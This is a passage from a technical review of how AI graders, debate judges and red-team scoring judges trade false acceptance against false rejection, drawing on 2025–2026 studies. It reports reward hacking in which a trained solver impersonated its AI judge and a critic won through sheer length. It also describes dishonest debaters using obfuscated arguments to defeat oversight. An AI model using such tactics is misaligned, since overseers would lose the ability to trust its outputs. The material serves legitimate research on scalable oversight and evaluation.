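A sound proof gets through only if all k checks accept it, so the chance of wrongly rejecting it is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With h = 0.7, f = 0.05 and k = 5, these are 99.8% and 22.6%. Using five checks instead of one reduces false acceptance from 30% to 0.2% but raises false rejection from 5% to 22.6%.

Independent checks would make the grader stricter and also better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones, because each check is a fresh look at the proof. In this example, d' rises from 2.2 to 3.6. Each additional check helps less, though. The fifth catches another 0.6% of flawed proofs but rejects another 4.1% of sound ones. If there are equal numbers of flawed and sound proofs, the fifth check is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than seven times as bad as a false rejection.

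Extra checks are more useful when most candidate proofs are wrong, as they often are on hard problems. If one candidate in ten is sound, only 26% of the proofs that pass a single check are sound, compared with 97% of those that pass five independent checks.

### Checks with the same blind spots

Repeated checks by one model are not independent, since some errors are easy to see and others fool the model nearly every time. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by letting the chance of acceptance vary from proof to proof. If it follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the chance that all k checks accept is

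a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The first factor is the average acceptance rate for one check, and the correlation between two checks of the same proof is 1/(a + b + 1). The table applies this formula to flawed and sound proofs with a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks | Flawed rejected, independent | Flawed rejected, correlated | Sound rejected, independent | Sound rejected, correlated |
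|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 91% | 84.7% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 33.7% | 17.9% |

Correlation between checks lowers the rejection rate for both flawed and sound proofs. Five correlated checks miss 4.9% of flawed proofs, about 20 times as many as independent checks would. The flaws that survive the first few checks are mostly ones the model is bad at detecting, so later checks rarely catch them. If the model can't detect some flaws at all, no number of checks will bring the false acceptance rate below the share of flawed proofs that contain only those flaws. False rejection rises more slowly as checks are added because they tend to flag the same sound proofs.

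Adding checks can lower the share of accepted proofs that are sound. In one of Han's examples, half the proofs are sound, and a single check accepts 67% of sound proofs and 30% of flawed ones. The sound share of accepted proofs peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because few sound proofs in this example are clear enough to pass nearly every time. Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Han recommends using a different model family or a different kind of evidence, such as a calculation, instead of running the same grader more times.

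The failure of majority voting also suggests that real checks are correlated. If they were independent, a majority vote of five checks with the rates above would reject 84% of flawed proofs and only 0.1% of sound ones, both better than a single check.

### Error rates on advanced proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts with PhD-level training label 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The researchers told each model to treat a claim as correct only if the proof adequately justified it, and to list any errors. They counted a proof as rejected if the model listed a substantive error.

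| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 1.4 | +0.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 1.3 | +0.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 1.5 | +0.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 | +0.8 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 1.5 | +1.1 | 54.4 |

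Claude Opus 4.8 scored more than 20 points below GPT-5.5 on balanced F1, but their d' values show that they were about equally good at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. Claude accepted far more of both. The d' comparison could miss some difference in sensitivity if the spreads are unequal, but most of the ranking seems to reflect how strict each model was under the same instructions. A lenient grader like Claude also suits the pessimistic rule better than GPT-5.5 does, because it wrongly rejects sound proofs much less often on each check.

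Kong and colleagues classified 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections as over-strict, meaning that the model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation choices as errors. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more of the flawed proofs but also more of the sound ones.

The labels were also strict, since a proof counted as sound only if the experts found no errors in it, even ones that a small correction would fix. If a grader accepted a proof with a minor sign error, that could therefore be counted as a false acceptance.

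Kong and colleagues also trained their own grader, which checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it passed every time. They measured the effect of each addition on 94 proofs held back from training.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.4% | 23.9% | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Trained with rewards for correct verdicts and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
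| Plus extra labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 20.2% | 43.2% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Plus repaired proofs as sound examples | 23.0% | 18.6% | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Plus eight passes | 15.0% | 20.6% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The extra flawed proofs made the grader more likely to reject proofs without making it better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs corrected this bias and raised sensitivity. The eight passes then lowered false acceptance by eight points and raised false rejection by two. If the passes had been independent, they would have cut false acceptance almost to zero and raised false rejection to about 81%. In Han's model, the small drop in false acceptance implies a correlation of about 0.8 between passes, although a sample of 94 proofs gives only a rough estimate.

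### Over-strict, or right?

Some apparent false rejections are correct. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that the progressive form had rejected but human graders had given full marks. In 20 such proofs, GPT-5-mini had found a critical error in 10 and a minor error in 6, and the errors it reported in the other 4 were nonsense. If those 20 are typical, half of its measured false rejections were correct. Gemini 3 Pro had found critical errors in 8 of 10 proofs. The errors reported by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense in 18 of 20.

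Farrag likewise found real defects in many programs that were labeled correct but that reviewers had rejected. Kong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.5, but they classified its complaints using labels from experts who had read each whole proof and marked the faulty steps. The same strictness can therefore look accurate or pedantic depending on how carefully people made the labels. Whether a proof should fail for a minor error also depends on the standard the operator chose.

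*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) shows that a grader can check steps strictly and still accept most sound proofs. On 21 research-level proofs, ordinary graders missed planted flaws and also rejected sound proofs over imaginary gaps or unstated notational conventions. An agent that checked each step caught all 10 flawed proofs and passed 8 of the 11 sound ones. It stopped on the other three because they left conventions unstated. It accepted one of those three once it had a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, so it had needed more information rather than a looser standard.

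### Checking the complaint before acting on it

A pipeline can reduce false rejections by checking each reported error. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, included such a check in a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A verifier then goes through it step by step and writes a bug report, separating critical errors from gaps in justification. An optional review deletes any reported bug that isn't real. The solver revises the solution to address the remaining bugs, and if it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times.

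With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems. When each model instead picked the best of 32 attempts, scores ranged from 21% to 38%. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates, but in their experience it seldom missed critical errors, and the passages it wrongly called critical almost always needed some revision anyway.

Suppose a review of complaints removes 80% of false ones and 5% of true ones. Then f falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and h from 0.7 to 0.665. Five independent checks would reject 4.9% of sound proofs instead of 22.6%, and would still catch 99.6% of flawed ones.

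In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier whose reports had to pass such a review. If rewarded only for matching the experts' scores, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason. They therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

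The meta-verifier can affect verdicts when it decides which complaints count. To label new proofs for training, Shao and colleagues had the verifier write several reports on each proof and the meta-verifier assess each complaint several times. A report counted only if most of these assessments confirmed it. A proof got a low score if enough of the harshest reports were confirmed, and full marks if no report identified a legitimate error. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure puts the burden of proof on the complaint, whereas the pessimistic rule rejects a proof even if the complaint is unconfirmed.

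On the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues stopped the search early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently rejected just 1% of sound proofs, 47% of sound proofs would fail this test. The problems the system fully solved still had proofs that passed all 64, which suggests false complaints about clear proofs were very rare or highly correlated.

### Doubts and defects in research provers

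*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving research-level theorems in which the verifier that guides the prover is instructed to "bias toward rejection in case of doubt". The verifier must reject a proof if any check remains unresolved, or if it has noted even a minor concern about a step the proof depends on. It must also identify the faulty step and say what repair is needed. If the theorem statement is ambiguous, it can leave the question open for a person.

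In *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), several reviewers read the finished proof, and the system merges duplicate criticisms but keeps every distinct objection. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if other reviewers approve. The review ties each defect to a particular section or claim, so the prover can repair that part, or look for a new strategy if the defect undermines the whole approach.

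Both systems use a more lenient rule once the prover can no longer respond. Yang and colleagues score final proofs with three graders and accept a proof if at least two pass it, though each grader must still treat uncertain steps as unproved. With h = 0.7, f = 0.05 and independent graders, this rule would reject 78% of flawed proofs and 0.7% of sound ones, compared with 97% and 14% if one rejection were enough. An author checked 10 accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This check did not measure false rejection, and its result is compatible with up to about a quarter of accepted proofs being wrong.

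For each theorem, Lin and colleagues chose between two finished proofs, one by Gemini 3.1 Pro and one by Gemini 3.7 Flash. They submitted the Pro proof if at least five of eight critiques judged it correct, and the Flash proof otherwise. This raised accuracy to 71%, from 55% for the better system alone. Wrongly rejecting the Pro proof did no harm if the Flash proof was also correct.

### When strictness costs only compute

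If a prover can revise its work or start again, a false rejection usually wastes time and money. Han makes the same point about systems that keep generating answers until one passes. With f = 0.05 and five independent checks, a sound proof has a 22.6% chance of failing one round but about a 1.2% chance of failing three in a row. The extra compute can still be large. Huang and colleagues' progressive workflow raised Gemini 3 Pro's total on the 2025 Olympiad from 13 to 22 points out of 42, but used almost eight times as many tokens as a direct attempt.

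Retries don't help if the grader reports the same false error every time, as it may when a proof relies on an unstated convention. The prover then has to recognise the misunderstanding and explain the step before its budget runs out. Retries also give flawed proofs more chances to pass, which makes the rule less strict over the whole search than in a single round.

Revision can also spoil a correct proof. Huang and colleagues found that their workflow wrongly changed some correct solutions, even though it improved accuracy overall. On one Olympiad problem, the direct attempt scored 6 points out of 7 and both versions of the workflow scored 4, although a difference on a single problem could be due to chance. A pipeline that kept earlier drafts could return to a proof it had abandoned because of a falsely reported error.

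A strict rule can permanently reject a correct result when its verdict is final, as in an examination or a benchmark. Kong and colleagues used their eight-pass grader to score models' proof writing, and GPT-5.5 got 64.5% on the undergraduate problems. If the grader made errors there at the same rates as on the 94 test proofs, about 77% of GPT-5.5's proofs were correct. The gap between the score and the true share of correct proofs is probably smaller than this estimate implies, because Kong and colleagues chose the test proofs for being hard to judge.

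## Debate judges and which side must prove its case

A proof grader that works alone has to find every flaw itself, which gets harder when the model writing the proofs is more capable than the grader. In AI debate, a second model helps the adjudicator, because it wins by exposing the first model's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which one won. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so a model trained to win debates should learn to argue for true answers.

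A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that submits a long, complex change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

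### How debate rules place the burden

The rules of a debate can assign the burden of proof even if the judge's prompt never mentions it. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for any opposing argument it fails to answer. Irving and colleagues chose a different rule for AI debate, under which a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. The judge then has to settle only one point, and a debater who adds a weak argument to a good case may lose because of it. The rule works less well when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence, since one bad piece may hardly matter. For such cases, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated that confidence.

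In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a debater could respond to a challenge by explaining why the challenge needed no reply. The judge decided when to end the debate and gave each answer a probability of being correct. Using probabilities postpones the choice of a default until someone has to act on them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model solved mathematics problems while a critic argued that the solutions were wrong. The judge had to rule only on the final answer. A flaw in the reasoning was therefore not enough to rule against the solver, because the answer could still be right, and a judge that noticed a flaw might have to solve the problem itself.

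Stating the burden of proof explicitly does not guarantee an even contest. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) gave both sides explicit burdens of proof on six policy motions and told AI judges to track dropped arguments. The side opposing the motion still won about 70% of the time. The judges may in effect have demanded more from the side proposing change. But they often disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates, and nobody knew which side should have won.

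### Flaws that neither debater can find

Which side wins when nobody finds a flaw matters most in long arguments. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, spelling out an argument so that a person could check each step may take more text than even the AI can write. Debaters therefore break a claim into subclaims, choose one, break that down in turn, and continue until they reach something a person can judge, which leaves most of the argument unchecked.

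*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem with this method. In tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error, but neither debater knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

A debater can defend a false claim F by picking an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then defend each of the two in the same way with new statements, which gives four subclaims. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, and still only one is false. An honest opponent knows that F is false but can say only that each subclaim has about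 a 0.1% chance of being false.

Now suppose an honest debater defends a true claim with 1,024 true subclaims, and the claim depends on all of them. A dishonest opponent can give the same reply, that there must be an error somewhere but it cannot say where. The judge hears the same dispute in both cases. Any subclaim the judge checks will be true if the argument is honest, and almost certainly true even if it is dishonest.

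If the judge accepts an argument unless someone finds a flaw, the dishonest debater nearly always wins. When one of an argument's 1,024 subclaims is flawed, checking one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the error, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 973 checks. If the judge instead rejects an argument unless every subclaim has passed a check, the honest debater loses whenever the argument is too long to check in full. In signal detection terms, the judge has almost no sensitivity, so changing the default only replaces false acceptances with false rejections.

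Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument for each of two physics questions, and each already had about 30 subclaims. To rule for the honest side on the final subclaims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws.

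### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a protocol around that kind of robustness, first published in 2025. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, never has to find a flaw and only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
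2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim. If they conflict with the estimator's earlier figure, the prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one. The estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's.
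5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

If the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 30%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, a prover that called 30% too low gains 0.6 times the stakes for that round. The stakes grow every round so that the gain from catching the estimator in a late contradiction outweighs any earlier losses.

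An obfuscated argument gains the prover nothing on average under these rules. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance, which is consistent because one of the ten must be false. The prover has no reason to think 90% is wrong for any subclaim it chooses. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. The burden of proof is on the prover because it has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and the estimator wins when neither player can locate a flaw.

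That burden can also defeat an honest prover. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator can give each one a 99% chance of being true and claim that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion certainly false. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains very little by exposing any of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for arguments that are stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to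 be wrong before the majority disappeared. A 1% chance of error in each study then gives the claim at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

The protocol comes with two guarantees for a debate of d rounds. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, its average payoff is at least

1 / ρ^(d + 1)

whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits its average payoff to

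(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d + 1) + η

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Apart from that margin, a prover that is right on 70% of questions can earn at most 70% of what an honest one is sure to earn, so training should favour correct answers. The limit on dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments. The cost falls on honest provers, since a true claim loses if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. The protocol accepts these false rejections to avoid false acceptances.

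The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's strategy depends on which prover it faces. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the construction uses the true answers. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The main theorem in the 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

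### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler test. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. The challenger then calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once, even if everything it said was true. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. At the end, a person judges the last subclaim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

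Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says 66 do. If the claim is false, the prover must have miscounted at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If the prover says only 50 papers support the claim, one miscounted paper would reverse the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. With a limit of 4 on ρ, the prover loses the second debate without anyone reading a paper.

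The burden of proof now changes during the debate. The prover first has to show that its argument is robust. After that, it wins unless the one subclaim a person checks turns out to be wrong, so a single debate is very lenient toward the prover. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 200 times would catch it about 96% of the time. Checking every subclaim instead would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000.

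The limit on ρ works like a standard of proof. Raising it to 50 would allow the argument from 50 papers, but three levels of such arguments would then need on the order of 125,000 (50³) debates instead of 64.

Unlike the 2025 protocol's guarantees, this one's hold for every question. An honest prover with a robust argument always wins, however the challenger plays, and the challenger can catch a dishonest prover without knowing which subclaim is false. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it only asks people for judgements and uses no knowledge of how they reach them. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw, so a cleverer protocol of this kind can't save true but fragile arguments without much more checking.

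Mathematical proofs are among the most fragile arguments because every step has to hold. This is also why many proof graders reject a proof on any reported error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical subclaims in the proof language Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### The last word and the stronger voice

No experiment by Kenton, Elasky, Carro or their colleagues varied the burden of proof directly. Doing so would require showing judges the same transcripts twice and changing only which side loses if neither proves its case. Their experiments do show how other features of a debate favour one side.

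AI debaters have an advantage when they speak last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate each other on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument in every round, and the first speaker could not answer the second's final speech. Each pair of models produced 290 verdicts. Without any bias, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and more than 162 only about 2% of the time. In all but one pairing, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. This bias comes from the rules, and debates in which both sides speak at once avoid it.

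The judge also seemed to have its own leanings. It favoured the same answer to a given question in 85.9% of sequential debates and 84.5% of simultaneous ones, although the debaters changed. Some answers may simply be easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether these leanings made the verdicts worse.

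Debaters adapt to what they think the judge believes. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with it, then let the model choose its side. One description portrayed a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the described judge would prefer, and did so much less often when they had no description. The real judge had no such persona and was told to be objective, so the persona affected which case the judge heard, but not how it ruled.

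A critic can also win too often because it persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. When the solver argued alone, it learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic with no word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem. The judge's errors then shifted towards rejecting correct answers, although its task was the same.

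Limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words restored the balance. With that limit, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. The critic earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded.

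Kenton and colleagues also tested a final rebuttal by the solver, so that the critic no longer spoke last. It made no difference with the normal judge. When the judge could not reason before answering and had to respond in under 50 words, the rebuttal made verdicts track the truth better and raised the solver's accuracy. But the rebuttal also gave this judge more information, so the gains may not come from the solver speaking last.

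### What a critic adds to a weak judge's verdict

A critic could help the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones, or merely make it more likely to reject any answer. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. The judge saw either the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), or a debate in which a critic also spoke. The critic could agree with the answer instead of alleging a flaw.

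The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. The first figure is for consultancy and the second for debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in Macro-F1, consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
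| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, although a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. False acceptance in those three fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejection stayed about the same. Judges that had only become stricter would also have rejected more correct answers, so these judges became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In consultancy, where judges heard only the proposer's defence, they accepted more correct answers on the puzzles but also more wrong ones, which is mostly a shift towards leniency.

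In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was when it saw the answer alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without testing them. This explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

When shown only an answer, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. The largest change in Opus's judgments with a critic was therefore that it accepted more correct answers. A sufficiently accurate critic can apparently correct a judge's bias in either direction.

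Further rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique gives most of the benefit at a lower cost. They did not train the debaters, though, so their critics had no chance to learn the tricks that Kenton and colleagues saw.

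### Whether judges revise a first verdict

A judge that already holds an opinion may treat it as the default and demand strong evidence before changing it. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues measured this by asking judges for a verdict before and after a debate (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. A total of 507 people took part across all their experiments.

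Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a prior belief by writing a general belief about the topic, either true or false, into the system prompt. The table shows the share of judges that chose the correct statement.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no added belief | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no added belief | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
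| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

People's accuracy improved significantly after a debate but not after consultancy, where it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return towards that level. The AI judges without an added belief had much less room to improve, so it is difficult to compare them directly with people.

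The AI judges mostly kept to the beliefs written into their prompts. After a debate, Sonnet moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. A single consultant had a larger effect and moved it away from that belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges given a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those given a false one. When two equally capable debaters roughly cancel each other out, the prior belief may decide the verdict. But the judges may also have kept to their beliefs because the prompts told them to, so this experiment can't distinguish resistance to persuasion from instruction-following.

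The rule for combining judges' verdicts can add its own bias. When panels of three Sonnet judges discussed a debate without having to agree, 25% of judges in the minority changed their verdict, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When Carro and colleagues required a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. People did better by voting without discussion. When confident judges' votes counted for more, human groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for any human group.

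## Automated scoring of red-team attacks

In red teaming, people or programs try to get a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A test can involve thousands of attempts, so researchers usually have an AI judge decide which ones succeeded. Unlike a debate judge, who hears two sides, this judge usually sees only the request and the response. Researchers use the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge scores as having produced harmful output, to rank attacks and compare the safety of models.

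Many responses are neither a clear refusal nor clear help, so their score depends on the judge's default. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that counts everything except a refusal as a success will score this response as harmful, but one that requires a plausible chance of harm will not. The first rule overstates both the danger and the attack's effectiveness, while a rule that is too strict makes the model look safer than it is.

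A judge can score a failed attack as a success (a false success) or a successful attack as a failure (a missed success). If a harmful response counts as flawed work, a false success is a false rejection and a missed success is a false acceptance.

### What counts as harm

Researchers often don't define a successful attack themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

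Definitions differ most over partial or useless help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as harmful if the model partly complied, even with heavy caveats or instructions that would not work. Wan and colleagues varied their standard with the request. For weapons or hacking, they counted steps towards the goal even if the steps would fail, but they counted fake news only if it could cause harm. The Codex reviewer similarly has a lower threshold for reporting more damaging bugs.

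*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores each response from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and from 0 to 2 on how much it helps someone carry it out. A response usually counts as a violation only if it scores 2 on at least one of these, so general background information is safe by default. Nine people who rated the same 40 responses agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88) but less well on the two scores (0.54 and 0.63).

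Some red-team requests are harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity. It judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. An automated judge that checks only whether the model complied would still count answers to the last two as successful attacks.

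### From error rates to a reported rate

Let p be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly scores as successes. On average, the judge reports

observed rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 20% of attacks really succeed. If a judge marks 90% of the successful attacks (h = 0.9) and 15% of the failed ones (f = 0.15) as successes, the measured success rate is 18% + 12% = 30%. For a second judge with h = 0.7 and f = 0.03, it is 14% + 2.4% = 16.4%. The two judges are about equally good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones (d' is 2.3 for the first and 2.4 for the second), but the second requires stronger evidence of harm.

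| True success rate | Reported with h = 0.9, f = 0.15 | Reported with h = 0.7, f = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 3% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 30% | 16.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 43.2% |
| 80% | 75% | 56.6% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a raw rate is too high when attacks rarely succeed and too low when they usually do. The errors cancel when the true success rate p equals f / (f + 1 − h), which is 60% for the first judge and about 9% for the second. Even the strict judge therefore overstates the danger of a very safe model.

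Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

This gives (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 20% for the first judge and (0.164 − 0.03) / 0.67 = 20% for the second. The denominator, h − f, is Youden's J.

A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. The first judge's precision is 18/30, or 60%, which gives 30% × 0.6 = 18%. This is too low because it removes the false successes but doesn't add the 2% of attacks that succeeded and that the judge missed. Dividing 18% by h gives the correct 20%.

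Precision also changes with the true success rate. If only 5% of attacks succeeded, the first judge would mark about 19% as successful, and its precision would be 24%. Someone who reused the earlier precision of 60% would estimate the true rate at 11%, more than twice the correct value.

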